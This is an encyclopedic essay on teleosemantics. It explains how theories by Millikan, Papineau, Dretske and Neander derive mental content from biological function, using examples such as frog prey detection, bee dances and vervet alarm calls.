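# Teleosemantics: biological function as the source of representational content

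## What a theory of content must explain, and what biological functions are

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about what makes a mental state or signal be about something. A belief can be about the weather, and a monkey's alarm call can be about an approaching eagle, but it is not obvious how a pattern of firing neurons or a burst of sound can be about anything. According to teleosemantic theories, a state means what it means because of its biological function, or the function of the systems that make and use it. On this view, a thing's function is what it did in earlier organisms that led natural selection, or a similar process, to preserve it. The name joins the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose, to semantics, the study of meaning.

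Philosophers often test these theories on the example of a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog picks its food by size and movement alone. It will starve among motionless insects, and it will leap at anything insect-sized that moves like an insect, including a dangled piece of meat. The experimenters recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. One group of fibres, the "convexity detectors", fired when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field and moved about there. These fibres did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, but they did when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. Changes in the general lighting had almost no effect on them.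 The experimenters wrote that they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers".

The fibres also responded to a black disk on a magnet, so their name may not describe what they represent. Their activity might represent a fly, something edible, or just a small, dark moving object, and philosophers still dispute which.

### Two questions about content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two things a theory of content must explain. The first is representational status, or why a state such as a neuron's firing counts as a representation at all. A frog's body temperature rises and falls with the weather, yet few people would call it a representation of the weather. The second is how content is determined, or why the firing represents one thing rather than another. A theory can explain one without explaining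 the other, and most of the debate has been about content.

Here, a state's content is the condition under which it is correct. The belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. Desires and commands also have content, which is the condition that would satisfy them. A state misrepresents when the condition it represents does not hold. Many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent anything. For example, a state that could not be false on a cloudy day would not be the belief that today is sunny.

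With sentences, the natural first answer to both questions is that somebody interprets them. "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means that Elvis once visited Paris because English speakers take it to mean that. But Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) points out that speakers interpret the sentence by having a thought with the same content, and that thought needs a content of its own. If a further thought has to supply it, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have content without an interpreter, which philosophers call original intentionality. One long tradition finds its source in consciousness, holding that the way a visual experience feels already presents a tree as being there. Papineau rejects this, arguing that states with the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing. The frog makes another approach attractive, because nobody inside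 it interprets whatever its optic nerve carries.

### The disjunction problem

The obvious alternative is a causal theory. In its crudest form, it holds that a type of state R represents the presence of an F if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the problem with this in 1987, which is that the theory leaves no room for error. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan to believe that a cat is there, and that one evening a small fox causes the same belief. We want to call that belief false. But on the crude theory, such beliefs represent whatever always causes them, which is now something that is either a cat or a small fox, so Joan is right about the fox. The same goes for any other mistake, since its cause becomes part of the content and the belief counts as true. This is called the disjunction problem because the content becomes a disjunction,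 "a cat or a small fox". In the frog's case, the theory implies that the fibres correctly detect the magnet-driven disk too.

A causal theorist can reply that a state's content is whatever causes it in good conditions, and that foxes seen in poor light are cases of bad conditions. This is sensible, but the theorist needs a way to identify good conditions without already using the content. Defining them as the conditions in which only cats cause "cat" beliefs would assume the answer. Biological function offers an independent standard, because good conditions could be those in which the perceptual system does what it has the function of doing. Not every teleosemantic theory takes this form, but all of them use function somewhere to allow for error. Rival theories may need function too. The philosopher Garson reports Karen Neander's observation that the plausible naturalistic theories of representation,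 including those that make no official use of function, all rely at some point on an idea of "normal" or "optimal" working.

### Selected functions

The notion of function that does this work comes from the philosophy of biology. Its best-known formulation is in Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*. Take an item X, such as a heart, in an organism O. It is a proper function of X to do whatever meets two conditions:

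1. Earlier items of X's type did it, and by doing it they contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors, that is, to their success in passing on genes, partly through relatives.
2. That contribution caused natural selection to favour the genotype of which X is the bodily expression.

Hearts pump blood, and genes for building hearts spread and persisted because this pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed. A selected function is an effect for which past selection favoured things of a type, so pumping blood is a selected function of the heart. Hearts have made a thumping sound for just as long, but the sound is a side effect because it did nothing to spread the genes.

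The word "caused" is important here. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, illustrates why with polar bears. Warm coats are also heavy, so bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats had exactly the same number of cubs. But selection favoured the coats for their warmth, because the warmth kept bears alive and the weight did not. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *for* warmth but only selection *of* heaviness. So only warmth belongs to the coat's function, even though the two properties always occurred together.

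Neander's definition requires that the effect help the organism, which also rules out a function for the segregation distorter, a fruit fly gene that Buller describes. The gene disables sperm carrying the rival version of the gene, so in males with one copy of each version it ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. This explains why the gene persists, but males with two copies of the distorter are sterile or die young, and biologists do not credit the gene with a function. It would have one if functions were simply whatever explains a thing's survival.

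Even with these limits, a trait rarely has just one function. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive, and selection favoured hearts for all of these effects. Papineau, borrowing an idea from Neander, calls the most immediate effect, pumping blood, the heart's specific function. If the lungs fail, oxygen no longer reaches the tissues, but the heart is still performing that function.

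### Why a present organ can have a function from the past

Explaining why a thing is there by its effects seems odd, since effects come after their causes. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought such explanations work only when somebody put the thing there for the sake of its effects. We can explain why a sundial has a pointer by saying that it casts a shadow, because somebody put the pointer there for that reason. Nobody put hearts into vertebrates, so for Cummins what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there.

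Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, answers that this overlooks ancestors. If pumping kept an ancestor alive, then it is among the causes of that ancestor's descendants and their hearts. The genes are causes as well, but nothing has a single cause. The answer seems right, provided we explain a heart's existence by the pumping of earlier hearts and not by its own.

History also makes malfunction possible. According to Garson, a trait's history determines which function it has, and its current dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. A trait can therefore have a function it cannot perform. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, because it descends from ears that selection favoured for hearing. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau mentions sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing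 so.

Millikan notes that an item can also fail with nothing wrong inside it, because the surroundings that helped its ancestors succeed are missing. This better describes the frog in the laboratory. Its eye and nerves are healthy, but the small dark thing moving in front of it is a disk on a magnet rather than the kind of prey that fed its ancestors.

Philosophers often call functions "normative", but in this debate the word means only that a thing can fail to do what it has the function of doing. It does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do, or about whether the function is good. Millikan compares functions to numerical averages, which are also norms in the sense that actual cases can depart from them, though a function is not an average. Teleosemantic theories thus try to derive the correctness and incorrectness of representations from wholly descriptive facts.

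### How recent the selection must be

Neander's definition doesn't say when the selection must have happened, which is a problem for traits whose use has changed. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, describes how penguins' ancestors were adapted to flight, and how their wings became flippers as penguins adapted to life in the sea. Selection once favoured those forelimbs for flying. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a trait its function, flying would still be a function of the flippers, and they would count as malfunctioning in every penguin because penguins can't fly.

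In the early 1990s Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This includes selection that only maintains a trait by weeding out harmful mutations. On this view, flippers have the function of swimming. Feathers can have the function of flight in birds that fly, even if they first spread because they kept animals warm, as one theory holds.

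Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a trait may be useful without having been recently selected for its usefulness. There may have been no variants for selection to remove, or selection may have removed them for some other reason. Biologists interested in how a mouse gene called Syk helps make immune cells bred mice without it. Most died before or soon after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may maintain such a gene for what it does in the embryo, even if it also benefits the immune system. Schwartz instead requires that selection favoured the trait for the effect at some time, possibly long ago, and that the effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. Buller goes further and drops the requirement of selection over competitors, so that an inherited trait needs only to have helped ancestors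 survive and reproduce.

Schwartz's version is easier to apply in practice, because a biologist can usually find out whether a trait has recently been useful but can seldom find out whether rival variants have recently died out. All these versions give the same results for hearts and flippers, but the choice among them affects when a representation's content changes. If a signal's content depends on a function, and that function depends on what the signal has done recently, then the content can drift over generations while the signal stays physically the same.

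### Causal-role functions

Cummins kept talk of functions but gave it a different purpose, which was to explain how a system works. A causal-role function is the contribution a part makes to some capacity of a larger system. For example, a physiologist explains how the body circulates blood by dividing the task into simpler ones, and the heart's part is pumping. A causal-role function doesn't depend on the part's history, but it does depend on which capacity we have chosen to explain. The heart's function is pumping when we are explaining circulation, but it is thumping when we are explaining the body's capacity to make noises.

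In Millikan's example of the rain cycle, clouds have the causal-role function of producing rain, since that is how they help to refill lakes and rivers. But rain is not the purpose of a cloud, and a cloud that drifts off without raining has not malfunctioned. On Cummins's account, a thing has a function only if it has the corresponding disposition, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping. Some defenders of causal-role functions reply that biology can do without the concept of malfunction, and others that to malfunction is just to work in a statistically unusual way.

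Garson emphasizes a second reason why selected functions suit a theory of content better. If a part's function depended on the interests of whoever analyses the system, content would depend on those interests too. Interests are themselves mental states with content, so the theory would be explaining content in terms of content. Past selection does not depend on anyone's interests. This argument does not prove that selection is the only suitable basis, and some philosophers build teleosemantics on functions that need no selection history.

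The two notions are still compatible. Millikan regards both as legitimate, and Buller argues that selected functions rely on causal roles. To know that selection favoured coats for warmth, we have to know what warmth contributed to an ancestral bear's life, and working that out is a Cummins-style analysis of the ancestor.

### The beginnings of the programme

Most teleosemantic theories place a representation between two systems with functions of this kind, a producer that makes the representation and a consumer that acts on it. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the motor system that shoots out the tongue consumes it.

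Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske worked out the first full theories along these lines between 1984 and 1988. They hoped to show that being about something is part of the natural world by explaining it in terms that are not themselves mental. Millikan had the broadest aims. Her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, introduced the term "proper function" to cover body organs, tools, words, customs and animal signals alike, because she thought that nearly everything people credit with a purpose or a meaning fits one pattern. She was not analysing the ordinary word "function", and compares her project to the discovery that water is H₂O. Dretske started from information theory. A state cannot carry the information that a cat is present when no cat is, so information alone cannot account for error. But a state can have the *function* of carrying that information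 and fail to carry it. Millikan and Papineau instead emphasised how the state's consumer uses it.

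## Content fixed by how a representation is used

On Millikan's theory, known as biosemantics, a signal's content depends on what its consumer does with it. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. To find out what the splash represents, Millikan would not ask what usually makes beavers slap the water, but what had to be happening around them for diving to do them any good. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy amounts to a procedure with four steps:

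1. Find the signal's consumer.
2. Find the consumer's selected function.
3. Look at the past occasions on which ancestral consumers performed that function and so helped consumers of their type to survive and spread.
4. Ask what had to correspond to the signal on those occasions to explain the success. That condition is the signal's content.

The other beavers are the consumers of the splash, and the function of their response is to escape danger. Diving achieved this when danger was nearby and otherwise wasted energy. So the splash represents danger at that place and time, and it is false if there is no danger.

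The procedure is the same when the producer and consumer are parts of one animal. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of supplying food, and in the past it did so when there was food in front of the frog. On Millikan's theory, the signal from the frog's eye therefore represents frog food, rather than a fly or a small, dark, moving object. A frog that snaps at a disk on a magnet misrepresents the disk as food.

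In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob reports one of Millikan's reasons for not starting from the information a signal carries. Whether a signal carries information depends on its cause, but a selected function is always an effect. Since a signal's cause can't be one of its effects, Millikan concludes that carrying information can't be the signal's selected function. Neander and others dispute this. Still, a clear advantage of starting from the consumer is that danger need not be present every time a beaver slaps the water. The splash only has to have matched danger often enough for beavers to benefit from diving.

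### Normal conditions

The third step considers only the successes that help to explain why the consumer exists today. Millikan calls an explanation of how a trait achieved such successes a Normal explanation, and the circumstances it must mention Normal conditions. She capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". Millikan (1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Any object coming too close to the eye can trigger a blink. Most blinks may be useless, but the reflex spread because of the few that kept something out of the eye. Likewise, a signal can keep its content even if it is false most of the time.

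### The mapping rule

A splash almost always belongs to a set of possible splashes at different places and times, each corresponding to danger at its own place and time. A mapping rule, in Millikan's terminology, pairs each signal in such a set with a condition in the world. Changes in the signal correspond to changes in the condition, so a splash further upstream represents danger further upstream.

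The honeybee's dance has a more interesting rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, waggling as it runs in a certain direction. Other bees follow the dance and then fly off to look for the nectar. How far they fly depends on the length of the waggle run, and which way they fly depends on its direction. Suppose a bee dances at hive *h* at time *t*, with a waggle run of length *L* at an angle *θ* from the vertical. The rule is then roughly:

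dance (*L*, *θ*, *h*, *t*) → nectar at distance *f*(*L*) from *h*, at an angle *θ* from the direction of the sun, at time *t*

Here *f* converts longer runs into longer distances. A run straight up represents nectar in the direction of the sun, and a run at a right angle to the vertical represents nectar at a right angle to the sun. The worker bees' task is to collect nectar, and this correspondence explains how their ancestors collected it by following dances.

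The rule also gives content to a dance that no bee has performed before, even if functions come from history and the dance has none of its own. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, explains this with an example of identical twins. One plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, while the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. Their ancestors may never have had calluses in the same places, but each callus has the function of protecting the skin just under it, which calluses have done for a very long time. A new dance likewise has the old function of directing bees to nectar that stands in the usual relation to the dance.

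Because a single rule must cover most past successes, lucky successes don't affect content. Bees might follow a mistaken dance and find nectar on the way, or wind might blow them off course and onto some flowers. Even if this happened to a few ancestral bees, it does not explain why bees dance.

Millikan uses the same point to answer an objection from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Suppose someone believes that all stars are hot. Some stars are too far away to ever affect the believer, so it seems that the belief could be just as useful if it were only about the others. Why, then, does it represent all stars? Millikan answers that people mostly use beliefs about "all" of something in small domains. For the belief that all the cookies have been eaten, for example, every cookie matters. If such cases established the mapping rule for "all", the rule applies even to stars that make no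 difference to anyone. This seems a good answer if people do have a general way of forming beliefs about "all" of something, which Millikan assumes for the sake of the argument.

### Papineau's schema and specific functions

Papineau also bases content on use. In his 2016 schema, a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E.

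Papineau applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees on hearing one call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. For the second call, R is the call, B is looking up, and E is survival. Looking up serves survival when an eagle is approaching, so the call represents an eagle. It would still represent an eagle if monkeys also regularly gave it in response to fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes, because those causes don't change which threat looking up suits.

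The monkeys can be said to interpret the call, but they do so by acting rather than by having a further thought, so there is no regress of interpretations.

Taking E to be survival works well enough for the vervets but is a problem for animals with separate desires. Suppose a thirsty animal sees a pool and goes to drink. If the purpose of its behaviour were simply survival, its state would represent whatever ensures that drinking there helps it survive, including its having a healthy stomach. Any state that guides behaviour would then tend to have much the same content, namely that the behaviour is good for survival.

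Papineau avoids this by taking E to be the consumer's specific function, the most immediate effect it has the function of producing. For a desire for water, this effect is getting water into the body. The desire has performed its function once the animal has drunk, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from benefiting the animal. The animal's state therefore represents water in the pool.

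A consumer's end can also be to produce another representation. In the visual system, some mechanisms detect edges, and others use their signals to build representations of whole objects. The signals represent edges because the mechanisms that use them treat them in ways that suit edges. On this view, what an animal represents depends on how its internal systems divide the work, so two animals that behave alike might represent different things. Beliefs can serve many desires, and Papineau explains their content through the content of the desires they help to satisfy. Philosophers still disagree about whether "the most immediate effect" always picks out just one effect.

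### Signals that describe and direct at once

The beaver's splash represents danger, but it also makes other beavers dive. Millikan thinks simple signals like this have both descriptive and directive content. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a list of groceries. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if it is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory. For Millikan, a shopping list is directive because its function is to guide its user to bring about what it represents. An inventory is descriptive, and its content is the condition that must hold if its user is to succeed in the Normal way.

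When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. The call has the function of getting the chicks to come and eat, so its directive content is something like "come here now and eat". The call performs this function in the Normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so its descriptive content is something like "there is food here now". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee dance is another example because it represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

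Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than either a description or a command, rather than a combination of the two. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal, and to use a pure command, it must combine it with facts, both of which take inference. A chick needs no inference if the call leads directly to movement. Beliefs and desires would then have evolved later, as more specialized representations. Millikan suspects that people also have pushmi-pullyu representations. For example, an intention to travel tomorrow directs what someone will do, but also describes their future so that they can plan around it.

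In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that this proves too much, because it implies that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu representation. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer with some function, so there is always an effect that the representation has the function of helping to produce, which seems to give it directive content. There is also always a condition that explains the consumer's past successes, which gives it descriptive content. But the order "Close the door!" seems to be a pure command, and many beliefs seem to be pure descriptions. Artiga adds that a main reason for giving simple signals directive content was the hope of explaining where pure commands come from.

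Defenders can reply that a state has directive content only if it is closely tied to a particular response. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet doesn't direct me to do anything in particular, since I might take the umbrella out, leave it there or conclude that Susan has returned it. Artiga answers that the belief would then lose its descriptive content too. That content is supposed to be the condition that explains how the consumer produces its effects, so a belief with no particular effects would have no particular condition as its content.

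Artiga's answer seems too quick, because different effects can depend on the same condition. The umbrella has to be in the closet both for me to fetch it and for me to reach a true conclusion about Susan in the Normal way. So the belief could have a definite descriptive content without directing any particular action. But the objection does show that the theory is incomplete. If only some of the effects that a representation has the function of producing are part of its directive content, we need to know which ones.

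### Oxygen, infected flies and crows

Papineau's schema requires C to ensure that the behaviour achieves its end, but an eagle overhead doesn't ensure that looking up will save a monkey. The monkey also needs oxygen, as did every ancestor that escaped an eagle. Critics have asked whether consumer-based theories imply that signals represent such background conditions, so that the frog's signal would represent oxygen and gravity as well as food.

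One reply is that content includes only what appears in the least detailed Normal explanation. In Artiga's example, a complete explanation of how hearts have circulated blood would include gravity, but the least detailed one would not. The least detailed one would still include the heart's oxygen supply, however, so this reply may not be enough to exclude oxygen. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's simpler answer is to count only conditions specific to the signal, leaving out those that hold just as much when the signal is absent. This excludes oxygen, which is around the frog whether or not its eye is signalling.

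Millikan answers by appealing to the mapping rule. Bees that follow a dance will not reach the nectar if the weather is too bad or a bee-eater catches them on the way. But the dancing bee cannot systematically vary its dance with the weather or the presence of bee-eaters, so the dance represents neither. This reply also works for conditions that change from one occasion to the next.

Neander argues that Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal an absurdly specific content, such as "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by". A frog gains nothing from eating a fly that gives it a fatal disease, or from catching a healthy fly if a nearby crow then eats the frog. The flies that helped ancestral frogs were healthy ones, caught when no crow was about to strike. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing signals with this content only if something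 reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This reply means that the producer of a signal limits its content too, although many readers had taken Millikan to hold that content depends on the consumer alone.

Withrington objects in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that Millikan's idea of sensitivity amounts only to correlation, which is too weak to exclude these contents. The frog's signal raises the probability that food is present, and since most food is healthy, it also raises the probability that healthy food is present. Withrington finds the same problem in the vervets' alarm calls. A leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed is little threat, so running from it brings no benefit. The "leopard" call should then represent a carnivore that is hungry or has cubs, though vervets can't tell which leopards these are.

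Millikan could require, beyond correlation, that the producer respond differently when the condition is absent. The frog's visual system responds the same way to infected flies, so the signal would not represent healthy food. But it also responds the same way to a disk on a magnet, so the signal would not represent food either. Millikan needs a requirement that rules out healthy food as the content without ruling out food.

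Requiring a general explanation may help, because the presence of food explains why catching small moving things kept frogs alive, while the absence of disease and crows explains only why nothing went wrong. This distinction is less helpful with the leopard. A leopard with no interest in hunting was not a threat, so its hunger seems to be part of why running helped.

### The kimu

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski described an imaginary species called the kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because kimu that have it avoid them.

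Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B represents red. But on Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that absence explains how climbing the hill helped the kimu's ancestors. The kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it.

Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf, arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not represent something as food, because it can't see that the thing is nutritious. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion on the grounds that we attribute contents to make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill. Price also assumes that we attribute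 contents to show that behaviour is reasonable, whereas a scientist studying vision may only want to explain how the animal finds its way to the hilltop.

Millikan's argument about the tortoise shows that a theory should allow animals to represent properties they can't see. But it doesn't show that the kimu represent this one, and the red flag is strong evidence that they don't. Papineau's specific functions might give a more plausible result. If the kimu's desire has the specific function of getting them to something red, as thirst has the function of getting water into the body, then B could represent something red even when reaching it does them no good. But the desire's specific function could also be to get them to high ground, or away from snorf, and the story doesn't determine which is right.

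The kimu are imaginary, but Withrington describes a similar case in Spix's disc-winged bats. These bats roost in rolled leaves that are scarce and don't last long. A bat inside a suitable leaf makes calls that guide other members of its group to it. Biologists who study the bats say that the calls convey the location of a roost. Yet roosts are valuable partly because they protect the bats from predators, so on Millikan's theory the calls should represent, at least in part, a place safe from predators.

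Withrington thinks we should test theories of content against the contents that biologists attribute when they explain behaviour, because philosophers' intuitions disagree and often follow their theories. This test also counts against "frog food". A frog that leaps at a dangled piece of meat has found something nutritious, so on Millikan's theory its signal is true. But the experimenters who recorded from the frog's optic nerve described such a frog as fooled, since it treats the meat as a living insect. Biologists could be wrong about a particular signal, but their descriptions explain what animals do, and we need a good reason to accept a theory that departs from them. Withrington keeps the requirement that the represented condition make the receiver's response beneficial, and adds that it must be among the causes that normally lead the sender to signal. On this proposal, the bats' call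 represents a roost, and the vervets' call represents a leopard, whether or not the leopard is hungry.

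## Content fixed by the information a representation is meant to carry

Withrington proposes that a signal represents something that normally leads the sender to produce it, which shifts attention from the signal's consumer to its producer. According to informational teleosemantics, a state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to or carrying information about.

### Dretske's indicators

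Fred Dretske called the carrying of information "indicating", and defined it strictly. A state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if C holds and

P(C | R) = 1

under certain background conditions. In other words, once R has occurred, C is certain. A doorbell's ringing indicates that somebody is pressing the button, provided the wiring is sound. Dretske called such provisos channel conditions. An earlier version of the definition also mentioned what the receiver of the information already knew. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dretske had to remove this because knowledge itself has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

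On this definition, nothing can indicate falsely. If a short circuit rings the bell, the ringing does not indicate that somebody is at the door. Looser definitions of information have trouble with error too. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer at first reaches left for things on the right, apparently because the visual system misrepresents where they are. But the flipped image varies with the positions of things just as closely as the normal one, so both visual systems carry the same amount of information.

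In 1986 Dretske added functions to his theory to allow for misrepresentation. On this version, a state R represents a condition C if R has the function of indicating C, and R can have that function even when it fails to indicate C.

Few biological signals make anything certain, so much depends on the channel conditions. Many later theories require less than certainty. In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) holds that a state carries information about a condition if the state's occurrence makes that condition more probable. But Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that the newer theories still don't fully solve the problem of error, and that they also assign contents at the wrong distance from the state, a problem Dretske had already encountered.

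### The bacteria and the problem of distal content

Dretske's example was a kind of marine bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align them with the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (Scientific American, 1981) described how the field lines slope, so that a bacterium swimming along them travels down towards the mud. The sediment there has little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards, where they die.

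Whether this is a case of misrepresentation depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they misrepresent where the sediment is, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working properly and the bacteria are unlucky. Past selection doesn't seem to favour either answer, because the magnetosomes indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

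Giving the bacteria a second way to find the sediment would not be enough to make the content determinate. If they also had a light sensor, and either the sensor or the magnets could produce the same internal state, that state would no longer indicate the magnetic field in particular. It could still have the function of indicating "this magnetic direction or dim light". Dretske argued in 1986 that determinate content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, though he later dropped this as a general requirement.

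It may not matter much whether bacteria represent anything, but the same problem arises for every perceptual state. In Piccinini's example, a flower reflects light, the light activates the retina, and the retina sends signals along the optic nerve to the brain. The resulting brain state correlates with every step in this chain. The flower is a distal cause of the state, and the light at the eye is a proximal cause. The problem of distal content is to explain why the state represents the flower and not the light. Perception seems to represent distal things, since someone who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if they had seen only a pattern of light.

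Consumer-based theories can easily explain why a frog's visual signal represents prey rather than the light reaching its eye, because only the prey feeds the frog. An informational theory can't appeal directly to what is useful to the consumer, so it needs another reason to prefer the prey, which is the more distal cause of the signal.

### Functions of responding to something

In a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Martinez calls Neander's theory by far the most developed theory that bases content on the producer's function. The theory must first answer Millikan's objection that functions are effects, while information depends on causes.

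Neander answers that many systems have response functions, which are functions of doing one thing in response to another. For example, many animals produce melatonin, which makes them sleepy, as the light fades. Producing it at dawn or at random would have been much less useful, so selection favoured producing it in response to fading light. The function therefore includes the trigger as well as the effect. In the same way, a visual system can have the function of changing into a certain state in response to something red. Neander counts this as carrying information because, on her definition, one event carries information about another if the other caused it.

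Martinez accepts that response functions exist, but doubts that they give representations themselves a function of carrying information. The system that makes melatonin may have the function of making it at nightfall, but the melatonin's function is to cause sleepiness, not to carry information about the time of day. Neander defines a state's information-carrying function as its producer's response function, but Millikan already accepts functions of this kind. In 1984 she described a device in the chameleon whose function is to match the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on. Neander and Millikan therefore disagree about which functions determine content. Neander's case for the producer's function depends largely on research into how toads and frogs catch prey.

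### What makes a toad turn towards prey

When Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the frog's optic nerve, they first looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active. They then looked for the aspect of that stimulus that the fibre's response depended on, where changes in everything else made little difference. This was mostly the local pattern of variation in light, not light intensity.

From the 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues studied prey-catching in toads in a similar way. doc.surf's *Vision in toads* describes how Ewert put a toad in a small glass cylinder and moved a cardboard stripe around it. Toads turn towards prey before catching it, so the rate of turning measured how strongly the stripe attracted them. Ewert could then change one property of the stripe at a time.

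Toads turned readily towards a stripe that moved lengthways, as a worm does. They responded much less when the same stripe stood upright and moved sideways, which the researchers called an "antiworm". The direction of travel made no difference to this preference. Toads also took distance into account and responded to an object's actual size, not just the size of its image on the retina.

The researchers then recorded from neurons in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. One class of cells, T5(2), responded to the stripes much as the whole animal did, strongly to worms and weakly to antiworms. None of the neurons responded to only one configuration.

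Brain damage can remove this selectivity. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Ewert's work suggests that this happens because cells in a neighbouring region, the pretectum, normally inhibit cells in the tectum, which helps the animal tell prey from other moving things.

These results are good evidence that the response is driven by visible features rather than food value. A cardboard stripe is inedible in any orientation, yet turning it upright greatly weakens the response. A frog will starve among motionless insects, even though they are nutritious. Neander concludes that T5(2) activity represents something small and elongated moving along its longer axis, and that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving.

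But the experiments don't refute the view that these states represent food, because Millikan could accept all the results as an account of how toads and frogs detect it. Neander therefore adds an argument about what scientists use content to explain. Researchers who study toad vision want to know how the animal distinguishes a worm from an antiworm, and "food" doesn't help explain this because neither stripe is food. Standard theories of vision also hold that visual systems represent an object's surface features before anything deeper about it. If the toad's visual system represented only food, it would skip this step. The argument is persuasive if the purpose is to explain how toads see. Neander allows that "food" may suit other purposes, such as making sense of an animal's behaviour in everyday terms.

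### Neander's two conditions

On Neander's theory, a state R in a sensory system S represents C, and not some more proximal condition Q, if it meets two conditions:

1. *Response:* selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
2. *Distality:* if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to Q, it did so because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

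The response condition determines which properties of an object a state can represent. S must respond to C because it is C, not because of some other property that usually accompanies it. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had, and no frog's visual system ever responded differently to two objects that looked the same but differed in food value. So selection can't have favoured frogs' visual systems for responding to food value, even though responding to small moving things was useful because of their food value. For the same reason, the frog's signal doesn't represent the absence of disease or of crows, and the imaginary kimu represent red, not the absence of predators.

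The distality condition determines which part of the causal chain a state represents. A toad's visual system responds to worm-like objects by responding to the light they reflect, so it has the function of responding to both. But responding to the light was useful as a means of responding to the object, and not vice versa, so the toad's visual state represents the object.

Neander also requires resemblance. Sensory systems usually respond to a range of values, such as many colours. Relations among the inner states should mirror relations among these values, so that similar states represent similar colours. Like Millikan's mapping rule for new bee dances, this requirement is meant to allow a state to represent a shade of blue that the system has never encountered.

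On this theory, a healthy frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a disk on a magnet, because the disk is small, dark and moving, as the frog's signal represents it to be. The theory allows for error in a frog with a damaged thalamus, or in a person who sees a grey patch as red because of the colours around it, but misrepresentation is rarer than on Millikan's theory. If the laboratory frog is fooled, it must be fooled about something other than what its visual signal represents. That seems reasonable, since the signal can be accurate and still lead the frog to snap at something that isn't food.

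### Does the theory reach the object?

Neander rejects "food" as the content of the toad's representation partly because toads also respond to cardboard, so they detect food only approximately. But as Martinez points out, toads detect small elongated objects only approximately too. The right pattern of light would produce the same response with no such object there.

A result from information theory called the data-processing inequality makes this more precise. Let W be the visible features of a worm, L the light reaching the toad's eye and T the activity of the T5(2) cells. If W affects T only through L, then

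I(W; T) ≤ I(L; T)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. The cells always carry at least as much information about the light as about the worm. So if content depended on how much information a state carries, or on exactly what it can discriminate, a distal object such as the worm could never be a better candidate for the content than the light.

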